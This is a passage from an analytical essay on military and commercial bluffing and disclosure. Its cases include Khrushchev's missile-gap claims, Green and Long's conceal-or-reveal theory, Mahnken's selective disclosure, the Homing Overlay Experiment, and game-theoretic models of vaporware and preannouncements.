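The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, soon claimed far more than Sputnik had shown. *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (Mihalka, 1982) lists his claims. Shortly after the launch, Khrushchev said the Soviet Union had all the rockets it needed. In November 1958 he began to say that ICBMs were in production, and in February 1959 he insisted that this was "not just to hear ourselves talk." By November 1959 he was claiming a stockpile large enough to wipe out every probable opponent.

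Khrushchev didn't say how many missiles he had. When American officials suggested that the number was small, the Soviets replied that they had enough. His defence minister added that launch sites were easy to hide, so there might be some even if American spy planes found none. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Khrushchev also boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he said that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

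These claims took no effort to make and came from a leader with an obvious reason to exaggerate, so in theory the Americans should have ignored them. Instead, a CIA paper of June 1959 accepted as fact that mass production had begun. The CIA's compilation of Khrushchev's speeches (1960) found that his estimate of Soviet strength grew increasingly confident, as if he believed what he was saying.

The successful launches had made Khrushchev's claims plausible. Mihalka cites Ladislav Bittman, a former Czechoslovak intelligence officer, who wrote that a deception must at least partly match reality or what people already believe. Khrushchev's deception partly matched both, since the rocket worked and many American officials already thought the Soviet Union was preparing to attack them.

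### The number 500

A Soviet air display had already misled the Americans. In July 1955, American military attachés in Moscow counted 28 new Bison heavy bombers flying past in three groups. Analysts assumed the Soviets had about twice as many, and by 1956 they were predicting that the Soviets could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* says the Soviets had apparently flown the same 10 aircraft past the stand in different formations, but the journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, says nobody ever confirmed this. The Soviets eventually built fewer than 100 Bisons.

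Mihalka thinks Moscow may have regretted the display. When the head of the American air force visited in 1956, the Soviets showed him only seven heavy bombers, perhaps to calm American fears. But the Americans kept overestimating bomber production until the end of 1957.

According to Kaplan, the figure of 500 came from American studies, which found that the Soviets would need about that many bombers to destroy their likely targets in the United States. Analysts assumed that the Soviets meant to do it. Economists at the CIA had noticed from the tail numbers on Soviet bombers that the factory was making them in batches of five, while the air force's forecast required batches of ten. After Sputnik, the air force dropped its bomber forecast but kept the number 500 and applied it to missiles.

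In November 1957, an official estimate predicted that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. There was very little evidence for the Soviet figure. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of 1958 counted four to six long-range missile tests in the previous year. In February 1959 the CIA (1959) still thought the Soviets would probably have 500 missiles in 1962 and might have them in 1961.

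After that the estimates fell slowly. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) show that the agencies' 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 differed widely. The army and navy expected 50 missiles on launchers, the CIA 150 and the air force 200. This table compares the main estimates with the air force's and with the number of launchers that analysts later established.

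| Date of estimate | Mid-1961, main estimate | Mid-1961, air force | Mid-1963, main estimate | Mid-1963, air force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 (CIA figures as main estimate) | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (for September) | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

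In mid-1961, the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers. The Arms Control Association similarly reports two Soviet missiles deployed at the end of 1960, and says the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during the supposed "missile gap".

### Why the estimates stayed too high

Some analysts did notice that evidence was missing. In late 1958, a panel of experts advising the CIA expected another 20 to 30 Soviet missile tests by the following July. By August 1959 there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviets weren't running a crash programme, but still thought they could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

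In 1960 Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that deploying 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers. Nobody had seen signs of construction on that scale. But American spy planes hadn't photographed most of the possible missile sites, so the air force could argue that the missiles were there. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of 1960 said that the agencies couldn't positively identify a single operational launch site outside the test range. It still concluded that factories had probably begun producing ICBMs in series in early 1959, as Khrushchev had claimed.

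Several of the people assessing the Soviet missile threat stood to benefit if it looked large. The US Air Force wanted more missiles. Senator Stuart Symington, who hoped to become president, accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet testing. His information came from Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas missile. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. Khrushchev's bluff might have failed with a less receptive audience, so its effect is hard to separate from that of American politics.

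### How the bluff ended

Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on May 1, 1960, ending U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. That August, the secret American satellite programme Corona returned its first film. One mission produced more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights had. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax.

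Satellites let American analysts show that expected Soviet missile sites weren't there. The analysts thought the newer sites had eight launchers each, so 200 launchers would need 25 sites. By September 1961 the Americans had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas, and should have found at least 12 sites if there were 25. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), they had identified three for certain, all still under construction. The agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. They thought the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of the clumsy SS-6s and wait for a better missile.

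The air force still believed the Soviets had about 50 missiles, partly because it took their aggressive foreign policy as a sign of a substantial missile force. Khrushchev's threats had therefore helped persuade the air force that he had the weapons to carry them out.

On October 21, 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric described the real nuclear balance in a speech that Kennedy had approved. Time's *Our Real Strength* prints long extracts. Gilpatric said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles able to deliver nuclear weapons, and that even after a surprise attack it could strike back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed* also quotes his remark that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts.

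Gilpatric didn't show any photographs, so the public had to trust him, but Khrushchev knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had and could tell that the Americans now knew too.

Gilpatric later told WGBH that he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded by February or March that the gap was in America's favour. McNamara had said so informally to reporters, which embarrassed the White House. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric linked the October speech to the dispute over access to Berlin and to discussions among America's allies. The speech was meant to reassure the allies as well as warn Moscow.

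### Did the bluff help the Soviet Union?

Khrushchev's bluff may have discouraged an American attack while the Soviet Union had few missiles, and it cost much less than building them. In a January 1960 speech, he claimed to have enough rockets to destroy any attacker and announced a cut of 1.2 million troops. A later CIA study lists deceptive claims about missiles among the things Soviet leaders tried instead of a crash ICBM programme.

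But there is no good evidence that the United States would have attacked if it had known the truth. It had other reasons to hold back. The September 1961 estimate credited the Soviets with 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of America's allies in Europe. It found that most of the Soviet ability to strike the United States itself lay in bombers and submarines. An American president would have had to worry about these weapons even if he thought Khrushchev had no ICBMs.

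The bluff was also a poor way to force concessions. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms on Berlin. They refused, and he let the deadline pass in 1959, even though American estimates of his missile force were still far too high. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) examines the difference between what Soviet leaders threatened to do and what they could actually do.

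Mihalka concludes that the bluff embarrassed the Soviet Union and prompted an American build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. He also thinks Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 to make up for the weakness the Americans had exposed. The Soviets then greatly expanded their own force, to over 1,400 ICBM launchers by 1970.

The bluff can't explain all of this. Kennedy expanded the missile programme after his own officials had learned that the United States was ahead, and Gilpatric announced faster work on submarine missiles in the speech that exposed the bluff. Real Soviet tests would have alarmed the Americans even if Khrushchev had said nothing. Still, his claims helped keep the estimates high while the United States was deciding what to build. Any protection they gave him ended in 1961, but the American missiles stayed in service for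 years.

The bluff probably left the Soviet Union worse off. It might have helped if the better Soviet missiles had arrived before the American satellites, and Khrushchev couldn't have known in 1957 which would come first.

### Why a nuclear test is harder to fake

A country can't produce a nuclear explosion without a working nuclear device, so a rival that detects an explosion can be almost certain that the device works. Bomber and missile numbers are easier to exaggerate, because an air force with ten bombers can fly them past observers twice, and a leader with four missiles can say that he has hundreds.

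The rival can also check a test with its own instruments. Seismometers record the shock, and aircraft can collect radioactive dust if any escapes. A state could imitate the shock of a small nuclear explosion with thousands of tons of ordinary explosive, but that wouldn't produce the same radioactive material. A state can still conceal the full extent of its ability by testing a smaller device than it can build, and the explosion reveals little about how many bombs it has.

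The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and didn't announce it. American intelligence had thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Five days after the test, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the northern Pacific, and President Truman revealed the test on September 23. The Soviet news agency replied that foreigners might have noticed blasting for construction work, and that the country had known the secret of the bomb since 1947.

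The dust showed that Soviet scientists could make a bomb, but not that they had a useful number of them or aircraft that could deliver them to American cities. Still, the Americans had been wrong by almost four years, and they could reasonably wonder what else they had missed. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb to go ahead. Moscow's silence about its test had gained it less than a month, because a state can't avoid provoking its rival by hiding a test that the rival can detect.

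In 1961, Khrushchev announced the largest nuclear test in history almost two weeks in advance. On October 30, a Soviet bomber dropped the bomb over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. It exploded with the force of about 50 million tons of TNT, more than 3,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Its designers had reduced its power from a planned 100 million tons.

The explosion came nine days after Gilpatric's speech, but it wasn't a reply to him, because preparations had begun months earlier. It proved that Soviet scientists could build enormous bombs, but the Soviet Union wasn't weak in that area. The device weighed about 27 tonnes, too much for any missile then in service, and engineers had to modify a large, slow bomber to carry it. The CIA study lists very large explosions, like the missile claims, as an alternative to a crash programme.

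The United States didn't try to match the giant bomb. It did resume its own nuclear tests, underground in September 1961 and in the atmosphere the following April. But it would probably have done so without the bomb, because the Soviet Union had already ended a three-year pause in testing on September 1.

On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device underground and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion", meaning one for uses such as mining and earth-moving. Unlike Khrushchev, who had exaggerated what his rockets proved, India claimed less than other countries were likely to infer. The test showed that Indian scientists could set off a plutonium device, but not that India had a bomb an aircraft could carry or had decided to build one.

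Other governments paid more attention to the explosion than to India's description of it as peaceful. A device that can move earth can also destroy a city, and India could have promised peaceful use whatever it intended. Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, cut off nuclear cooperation with India. The main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sales of nuclear technology.

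India's first nuclear test made Pakistan's weapons programme more urgent, though Pakistan had already started it in 1972, after losing a war to India. Pakistan now had to plan for what India might do with the device, much as the Americans had planned for what the Soviets might do with the rocket that launched Sputnik. When India openly tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Pakistan carried out its own tests within three weeks.

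## How do states choose which weapons to show?

Some weapons work only as long as a rival doesn't know about them. For example, if a state has found a flaw in the software that controls its rival's missiles, it can exploit the flaw only until the rival notices and fixes it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call this kind of weapon a *clandestine capability*. Nuclear bombs and tanks, by contrast, still work after a rival learns about them.

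A state with a clandestine capability, such as a way to disable a rival's missiles, has three options. It can keep quiet, but then the capability won't deter anyone. It can announce that it is able to disable the missiles without explaining how, but the rival will probably dismiss an unproven claim. Or it can prove the claim by disabling a missile, but the rival's engineers will then look for the flaw it exploited. Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said of the Pentagon's policy in 2016, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." That policy leaves open which weapons to reveal and which to conceal.

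Hiding a weapon makes less sense when it would work just as well if rivals knew about it. Mahnken (2020) points out in *Selective Disclosure* that the Soviet Union built Perimetr but didn't disclose it for some time. The system, designed to launch a nuclear counterattack even if Soviet leaders were dead, could have discouraged an American first strike only if the Americans had known about it.

### Green and Long's two variables

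Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states can benefit from showing clandestine capabilities during a long peacetime competition, whereas most earlier research held that they have little reason to do so. The decision depends partly on how *unique* the capability is, meaning how hard it would be for the owner to replace, and on how *responsive* the adversary is, meaning how easily it could develop a countermeasure.

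Suppose a secret method of tracking submarines is worth 10 units a year to its owner and will be obsolete in ten years even if it stays secret. If the owner reveals it, the adversary will need either one year or eight to counter it. After that, the owner either has no replacement or can use other methods that provide 80% of the value.

| Can the owner replace it? | Time the adversary needs | Value lost by revealing it | Prediction |
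|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 year | 90 | Hide it |
| No | 8 years | 20 | Depends on the political gain |
| Mostly | 1 year | 18 | Depends on the political gain |
| Mostly | 8 years | 4 | Show it |

If showing the method would bring a political gain worth 15, the owner should show it only in the last case. If the gain is worth 30, the owner should show it in all but the first.

On the podcast of the journal *International Security* (2021), Austin Long explained why he and Brendan Green concentrate on peacetime. In a major war, a state will simply use a hidden weapon. In a crisis, it could reveal the weapon to make its rival back down, but the rival could fix the weakness it exploits and return to the dispute two years later. Long thinks a state has a better chance of making lasting gains in peacetime, when it can influence which forces its rival builds.

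### How well do the Cold War cases fit?

Green and Long's main evidence is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States was very good at this, and it had few other ways to get early warning that the Soviet Union was preparing for a major war. American officials also expected the Soviets to fix the problem fairly easily if they learned of it, for instance by making their submarines quieter. The officials kept the capability secret, as the theory predicts.

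John Walker, an American naval officer, and several associates then gave the secret to the Soviet Union. According to Long, the Soviets responded by building much longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay near home, protected by other Soviet forces. The United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost.

The leak is useful evidence because the Soviets reacted much as the Americans had feared. But Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, links the Soviet submarines' move towards home waters to improving missile technology and a longstanding Soviet preference for defence. The Soviets might therefore have made the move without Walker's help, though perhaps later.

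By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability to track Soviet submarines, and its admirals discussed this quite openly in testimony to Congress. The admirals had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines, whatever they learned from the testimony. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain" of American military industry and convince them they couldn't climb it.

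Long thinks this worked fairly well. However, Cote's history of submarine warfare dates the development of truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s, so the Americans may have been too confident, and their decision to talk may have been less wise than it seemed. That decision still fits the theory, which concerns what a state *expects* its adversary to be able to do. The publicity probably didn't cause the Soviet improvement, since a new submarine takes many years to design and build.

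In the early 1980s the United States allegedly developed a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear weapons. The United States had no obvious substitute for it, and the Soviets could have countered it easily, so the Americans kept it secret. The account comes from East German intelligence sources, which suggests the secret didn't last. Green and Long think the Soviets may have fixed the weaknesses in their nuclear forces by the mid-1980s.

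In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about how its forces had shot down a Korean airliner. The Americans had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces would have had to replace their procedures and encryption at great expense. Green and Long suggest this may be why the administration was willing to reveal the interception. But the administration also had an unusually good opportunity to embarrass Moscow, which could explain the decision by itself.

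These cases make the theory plausible, but a weapon's replaceability is easier to judge after seeing whether its owner revealed it. The submarine case is the most convincing because it compares the same two countries and the same kind of capability at different times.

### When others copy the weapon

A rival that learns about a weapon may build its own as well as defend against it. Allison and Herzog raised this risk in *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long about how technology spreads. It is the same problem as the spillover in Gill's model, except that states outside the original competition can also benefit.

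The risk that an adversary will copy a method can change the decision even when a countermeasure would take a long time. In the example above, an owner who shows an easily replaced method with a slow countermeasure loses only 4. If the adversary could also copy the method and use it to do 30 worth of damage, the total loss would be 34, so the owner should hide it unless the political gain was larger.

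States can reduce this risk, much as a laboratory can, by showing the result and hiding the method. In Holmes's example, a navy reveals the range and accuracy of an anti-ship missile but keeps the technical data secret. This works best when other countries already know that such a missile is possible but don't know how to build one.

### Showing a weapon to make the rival spend

Green and Long treat countermeasures as a drawback of revealing a weapon. Mahnken, writing for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a research institute in Washington, points out that provoking a countermeasure can also be the reason to reveal one. If a rival spends five times as much on defending itself against a weapon as the owner spent on developing it, the owner may come out ahead even if the defence works.

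He therefore says that, besides whether a rival can respond, a state should consider how much the rival fears the weapon, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, and how much time and money a countermeasure would take. The state should also consider how quickly it could produce something new once the countermeasure was ready.

Mahnken distinguishes *standard programmes*, which a government announces when it starts them, from *classified programmes*, which it reveals later. In what he calls *selective disclosure*, a government reveals a weapon to provoke a reaction. The weapon may be years from completion, or it may be a technical dead end that the government wants its rival to waste money on. Mahnken also suggests hinting at weapons that don't exist, though this can go badly, as it did with Khrushchev's missile claims.

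His example of a standard programme is the B-1, an American bomber designed to fly under Soviet radar. President Carter cancelled it in 1977 after four prototypes, and President Reagan revived it in 1981. The first production aircraft flew in October 1984, and the air force eventually bought 100. Because the programme was public, Soviet planners knew they would need fighters and missiles able to hit low-flying aircraft. The B-1 also influenced the development of the Tu-160, a Soviet bomber that looks rather like it.

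Mahnken discusses two classified programmes, the F-117 and the B-2. Both are *stealth* aircraft, which are difficult to detect with radar. The United States publicly confirmed in 1980 that it was working on stealth, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge the F-117 until November 1988, when it had been in service for five years. The air force displayed the B-2 to the public later that month, before its first flight.

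American officials hoped that the F-117 and B-2 would force the Soviet Union to rebuild its air defences. In 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that America's ability to get through Soviet airspace had already cost Moscow the equivalent of more than $120 billion. Mahnken, writing in War on the Rocks, counts the unveiling of the two aircraft among the successes of this approach.

The spending figures don't really establish that. Weinberger was defending his own bomber programmes, and he gave his figure before either stealth aircraft had appeared in public. The Soviet Union had already spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons between 1945 and the early 1960s, well before the B-1, and it kept spending about 15% of its military budget on air defence afterwards. American planners were taking advantage of an existing habit, so much of the money would probably have gone to air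 defence anyway. The United States also had to pay for its own bombers.

There is better evidence about whether the Soviets countered stealth. In 1988 the CIA thought that what the Soviets had learned about stealth might have helped them direct their research, but it had no evidence of a working countermeasure. Green and Long attribute the Soviets' lack of success partly to deception. French intelligence had obtained documents showing which Western technologies Soviet spies were looking for, and the United States allegedly used them to feed the Soviets false technical information. This would have let the Soviets learn that stealth worked without learning how to defeat it. The account relies partly on a CIA official who helped run the deception. The Soviets also had little time to respond, because the Soviet Union collapsed only three years after the two aircraft appeared.

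Hiding a weapon also has disadvantages. Security for the F-117 was expensive, and armed forces can't train properly with equipment that most of their members don't know about. France developed an early machine gun, the *mitrailleuse*, in such secrecy during the 1860s that its army had little chance to work out how to use it. The gun then made almost no difference in the Franco-Prussian War.

### The Homing Overlay Experiment

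Mahnken's remaining case is a demonstration of missile defence. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the US Army tried to destroy a dummy warhead by flying an interceptor into it. The interceptor used an infrared sensor to find the warhead by its heat. It missed in three tests in 1983. The Army reported a direct hit in the fourth test, on June 10, 1984.

The Army also had a plan to make near misses look like hits, as the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, confirmed in *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994). The plan was meant to influence Soviet views of American missile defence and the arms control talks. It was in place for the first two tests but didn't affect their results. The Defense Department dropped it before the third test and never told Congress about it.

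The investigation followed a newspaper report in which scientists from the project said the successful fourth test had also been rigged. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, they said the aim was to keep Congress paying for the programme. Former officials said Weinberger had approved the deception, but he would neither confirm nor deny this.

GAO didn't support the scientists' account. Its analysis of the data was consistent with a real collision, and it found that the interceptor used its own sensor rather than a beacon on the target. Some of the deception equipment was still on board, but the impact, not an explosive charge, destroyed the target.

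But the Defense Department had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see, and it hadn't told Congress that either. GAO considered the change to the target reasonable because engineers weren't sure how well the sensor would perform. That is fair for an experiment, but it makes the hit weaker evidence that the system could find a real warhead. So people can accept that the collision was genuine and still disagree about whether the Army presented it honestly.

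Any Soviet reaction to this one test is hard to identify, because Moscow was already responding to the much larger missile defence programme that Reagan had announced in March 1983. The risks of the deception plan are clearer, since a fake hit that fooled Soviet observers would have fooled Congress too. Once the plan became public, it also gave people a reason to doubt the real hit.

### Revealing a weapon during a crisis

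Green and Long think a crisis is usually a poor time to reveal a secret weapon. Jensen and colleagues (2024) look for exceptions in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They use a formal model of two states, an aggressor and a defender. Neither knows exactly how strong the other is, and each decides how hard to push partly by estimating its chances of winning a war.

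Suppose an aggressor would gain 100 by winning a war and lose 40 by fighting it. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, it expects to gain 10 and may attack. If the defender reveals a weapon that lowers this estimate to 30%, the aggressor expects to lose 10 and should back down. The weapon has to push the estimate below 40% to deter the attack.

Jensen and colleagues find three situations in which revealing a weapon makes sense:

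- **As a substitute for force.** One state is much stronger than its rival, but the rival doesn't realise it. Showing the weapon corrects the mistake more cheaply than sending a fleet. The rival's intelligence services have to notice the weapon and understand what it means.
- **To reduce risk.** The two sides are about equally strong, but one is gambling because its leaders think they are already losing ground. The other shows a weapon to remind them how badly the gamble could go.
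- **To compensate for failure elsewhere.** A state's forces have done badly in another war, and rivals have lowered their estimates of its strength. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show more new weapons for this reason after its losses in Ukraine.

The first of these follows most directly from the example. It is more doubtful that showing a weapon would restrain leaders who take risks to survive a power struggle at home, because they may not change course when their chances of winning a war get worse. A state that has just performed badly also has an obvious reason to bluff, so its rivals should ask for better evidence than usual. Mahnken warns that some of the weapons China and Russia have displayed may be "too good to be true".

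Jensen and colleagues illustrate the three situations mostly with imagined confrontations over Taiwan and in the South China Sea. They chose a model partly because states hide and exaggerate their strength so often that the historical record is unreliable. That choice is reasonable, but their conclusions still need testing against real crises. The model also doesn't resolve Long's objection that a rival can back down, develop a countermeasure and try again.

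### Does software fit the same pattern?

Long uses software as his example of a capability that an adversary can counter quickly. A programmer may be able to fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code and sending out an update, whereas making a submarine fleet quieter may take years. A state that has found only one way into an important enemy network should therefore keep it secret. In practice the update may take longer, especially on military equipment that its operators can't easily switch off, which gives the attacker a little more freedom to reveal what it knows.

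Software is also easy to copy. Another country that learned how the United States tracked submarines would still have needed ships and sensors to do the same. But if a state reveals a working method of breaking into a common program, criminals and other governments can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the update, including the state that revealed it. The danger that Allison and Herzog raised is greater for hacking methods than for most Cold War weapons.

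However, a state may be more willing to reveal a weapon that isn't unique. If it knows of dozens of flaws that its rival hasn't found, it can give one up and still have the rest. If it has a tool that keeps finding new flaws, it can give up many. It could prove its ability by disclosing a flaw and letting the rival fix it, without revealing how the tool works. Even after fixing that flaw, the rival would have good reason to worry about further attacks.

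## Do announcements of unfinished products keep competitors out?

A company that announces next year's software often can't offer proof because it hasn't finished the program, so customers and competitors have only a description and a date to judge it by. By contrast, a state that demonstrates an attack on its rival's software gives the rival something to check.

A *preannouncement* is a public statement about a product before anyone can buy or use it. If the product doesn't exist, arrives much later than promised or never arrives, people call it *vaporware*. *Vaporware* (Levy, 1996) quotes a computer dictionary that used the word for any promised software that missed its release date, usually by a long time. Levy, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, uses it only for announcements that a firm knows are false. A company that promises software for June in good faith but releases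 it a year late has produced vaporware by the dictionary's definition but not by Levy's.

Outsiders have trouble telling honest mistakes from lies. In a hypothetical group of 100 software companies, 80 announce dates they believe and 20 announce dates they know they will miss by a year. If the honest companies are also a year late 30% of the time, there will be 24 honest delays and 20 dishonest ones. After one such delay, an outsider should be only 45% sure that the company lied. Three in a row should raise that to 90%, but only if honest companies don't keep making the same mistake. Managers who are always too optimistic will miss three dates as well. Some companies also announce dates that their engineers consider possible but unlikely, and these are hard to classify as honest or dishonest even for someone who has read the internal emails.

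### When a true announcement does harm

An announcement can hurt a competitor by making buyers wait. Suppose an office would save $300 over the next year by buying an existing program now. A better program, due in a year, would be worth $800 more to it, but switching later would be too expensive. If the office thinks the better program is at least 37.5% likely to arrive, it should wait, and the seller of the existing program loses a customer before the better one is finished.

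Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, consider products that become more valuable as more people use compatible ones. In their model, everyone knows when the new product will arrive, and buyers believe the announcement because it is true. The announcement can still leave people worse off overall. For example, 100 people use an old word processor and another 50 are about to buy it. If the announcement leads those 50 to wait for a new, incompatible program, each of them gains 3, but each of the 100 existing users loses 2 because fewer people can open their files. The existing users' total loss of 200 exceeds the buyers' total gain of 150.

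Farrell and Saloner describe the existing users as "stranded". Later buyers may also suffer if they would have preferred the old program but can no longer find enough other people using it. Conversely, a better technology may fail because nobody wants to go first, since the first adopters suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else. An announcement can help by getting many buyers to wait and switch together, so preannouncements aren't always harmful when users depend on each other.

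### An early date as a sign of speed

A rival may also abandon its own product because it expects to finish second. In a 2001 model by Bayus, Jain and Rao, only the announcing firm knows how much its product will cost to develop. A firm with low costs can finish sooner, so announcing an early release date suggests that the firm will be a strong competitor. A firm with high costs may announce the same date to discourage rivals.

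A promised release date is believable only if missing it would hurt the firm enough. Suppose scaring off a rival is worth 9 points to a firm, and it loses 1 point of reputation for each month it is late. A firm that needs 18 months but promises 6 would lose 12 points, so it doesn't bluff. A firm that needs 12 months would lose only 6 by making the same promise, so it does. A rival that hears "six months" can therefore rule out the slowest firms but not the moderately slow ones. If it quits, it may give up a market it could have reached first.

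Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005), in *Vaporware*, criticise Bayus, Jain and Rao for assuming that a false announcement is costly without explaining where the cost comes from. This matters because a firm can often blame a delay on technical problems, and its customers may forgive it.

### Why rivals may believe a claim that is often false

An announcement can deter a competitor even if lying costs nothing and the competitor knows that some firms lie. In *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, Haan (2003) models an established firm that knows whether it will have a new version of its product ready next year. A competitor, which doesn't know, is deciding whether to enter the market with a product like the established firm's current one. It can sell that product profitably only if there is no new version.

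In a simple example, a market has 3.6 million possible buyers, and the amounts they would pay for the current product are spread evenly from nothing to $100. The incumbent sells it this year to the half who value it most. If the new version doesn't exist and the competitor enters next year, each firm sells 600,000 copies at about $16.70 and takes in $10 million. If the new version does exist, the competitor takes in nothing. Entering costs the competitor $4 million, and neither firm has any production costs.

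All incumbents claim to have a new version. If a share *f* of these claims is false, the competitor expects to take in *f* × $10 million, so it breaks even when

*f* = $4 million / $10 million = 40%

When the competitor knows that 30% of the claims are false, it expects only $3 million and stays out. When 50% are false, it enters, even against incumbents that do have a new version. False announcements can keep it out because it can't tell them from true ones, and a larger share can be false when entry costs more. If entry cost $1 million, the competitor would stay out only if fewer than 10% of the claims were false. If it cost more than $10 million, the competitor would stay out even if it knew the incumbent was bluffing.

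A bluffing incumbent that keeps the competitor out can sell 900,000 copies next year at $25, which brings in $22.5 million instead of $10 million. To keep up the bluff, it must sell as many copies this year as an incumbent with a new version would. Haan proves that the two kinds of incumbent always behave the same way in equilibrium, because one with nothing new always does better by copying one with a new version.

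Buyers expect the current product to lose its value if a new version arrives, so what they will pay for it this year depends on how much they believe the announcement. This table uses the same market, with 30% of announcements false, and leaves out anything buyers gain from the new version.

| Situation | Price this year | Price of the same product next year | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
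| New version exists, and everyone knows | $50.00 | No longer worth buying | $45.0 million |
| New version exists, but buyers are unsure | $57.50 | No longer worth buying | $31.5 million |
| No new version, and everyone knows, so the competitor enters | $72.73 | $18.18 | $157.7 million |
| No new version, but buyers are unsure, so the competitor stays out | $57.50 | $25.00 | $177.8 million |

Buyers lose when the announcement is true. They pay $7.50 more for a product that will soon be out of date because they suspect the incumbent of bluffing. When the announcement is false, next year's buyers pay more, but this year's buyers save more than that because they feared a new version that never comes. On average, buyers are about 4% worse off than if they had known the truth.

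Haan also notes that the chance to bluff can encourage research. An incumbent whose research has failed can still pretend to have a new version, which it couldn't do if it had never tried to develop one. In the example, this would make the incumbent willing to spend about $8 million more on research with a 70% chance of success. Buyers might then get new products they otherwise wouldn't have.

### When a reputation keeps firms honest

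The incumbent in Haan's model makes only one announcement. A firm that expects to announce more products later has more reason to tell the truth. Choi and colleagues show how much this matters in a model where a firm develops two products, one after the other. Only the firm knows how likely it is to produce good ones, and buyers learn each product's quality when it arrives.

Suppose the firm's chance of producing a good product is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. The firm earns 11 from each buyer who waits for a good product and 7 from each who waits for a poor one. It has just learned that its first product will be poor. If it admits this, 100 of 1,000 possible buyers will wait. If it claims that the product is good, 460 will wait, so lying earns it an extra 360 × 7 = 2,520.

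Buyers remember the lie when the firm announces its second product, so only 240 wait for it, compared with 520 if the firm had told the truth about the first. A firm with an 80% chance of producing a good second product expects to earn 10.2 from each waiting buyer. Losing 280 of them would cost it 2,856, so it tells the truth. A firm with a 20% chance expects to earn 7.8 from each, so lying costs it only 2,184, and it lies. Firms lie when their chance is below 50%. Buyers can work this out, so hearing that the first product is good raises their confidence that it is from 50% to 57%.

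Preannouncements therefore become partly honest, because firms that expect to make good products later have the most to lose from a bad reputation. Buyers learn nothing from the announcement of the second product, since the firm has no later sales to protect. Choi and colleagues find that buyers do better on average when firms can make preannouncements, even misleading ones, because buyers can discount the claims and still learn something. But the model leaves out the stranded users in Farrell and Saloner's model, and Choi and colleagues say that including them could reverse this result.

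Levy describes a false announcement as a way for a firm to trade its reputation for users. In his model, a firm will release an upgrade early, late or very late, and buyers prefer a product they expect many others to use. Announcing an early date wins users immediately. If buyers would respond to a missed date by suspecting the worst, the late firm tells the truth, because being caught lying would make it look very late. The very late firm lies anyway, because by the time buyers find out, it has so many users that new customers still prefer its product to its competitor's. The length of a firm's expected delay therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will lie about the date.

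Buyers also have more ways to catch a false announcement than they did in the 1990s. Mukherjee argues in *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media* that attention from consumers and the press makes vaporware much more damaging to a firm once people discover it. This attention should do more to expose false claims about products that people can test for themselves than to expose vague promises.

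### When an incumbent prefers to say nothing

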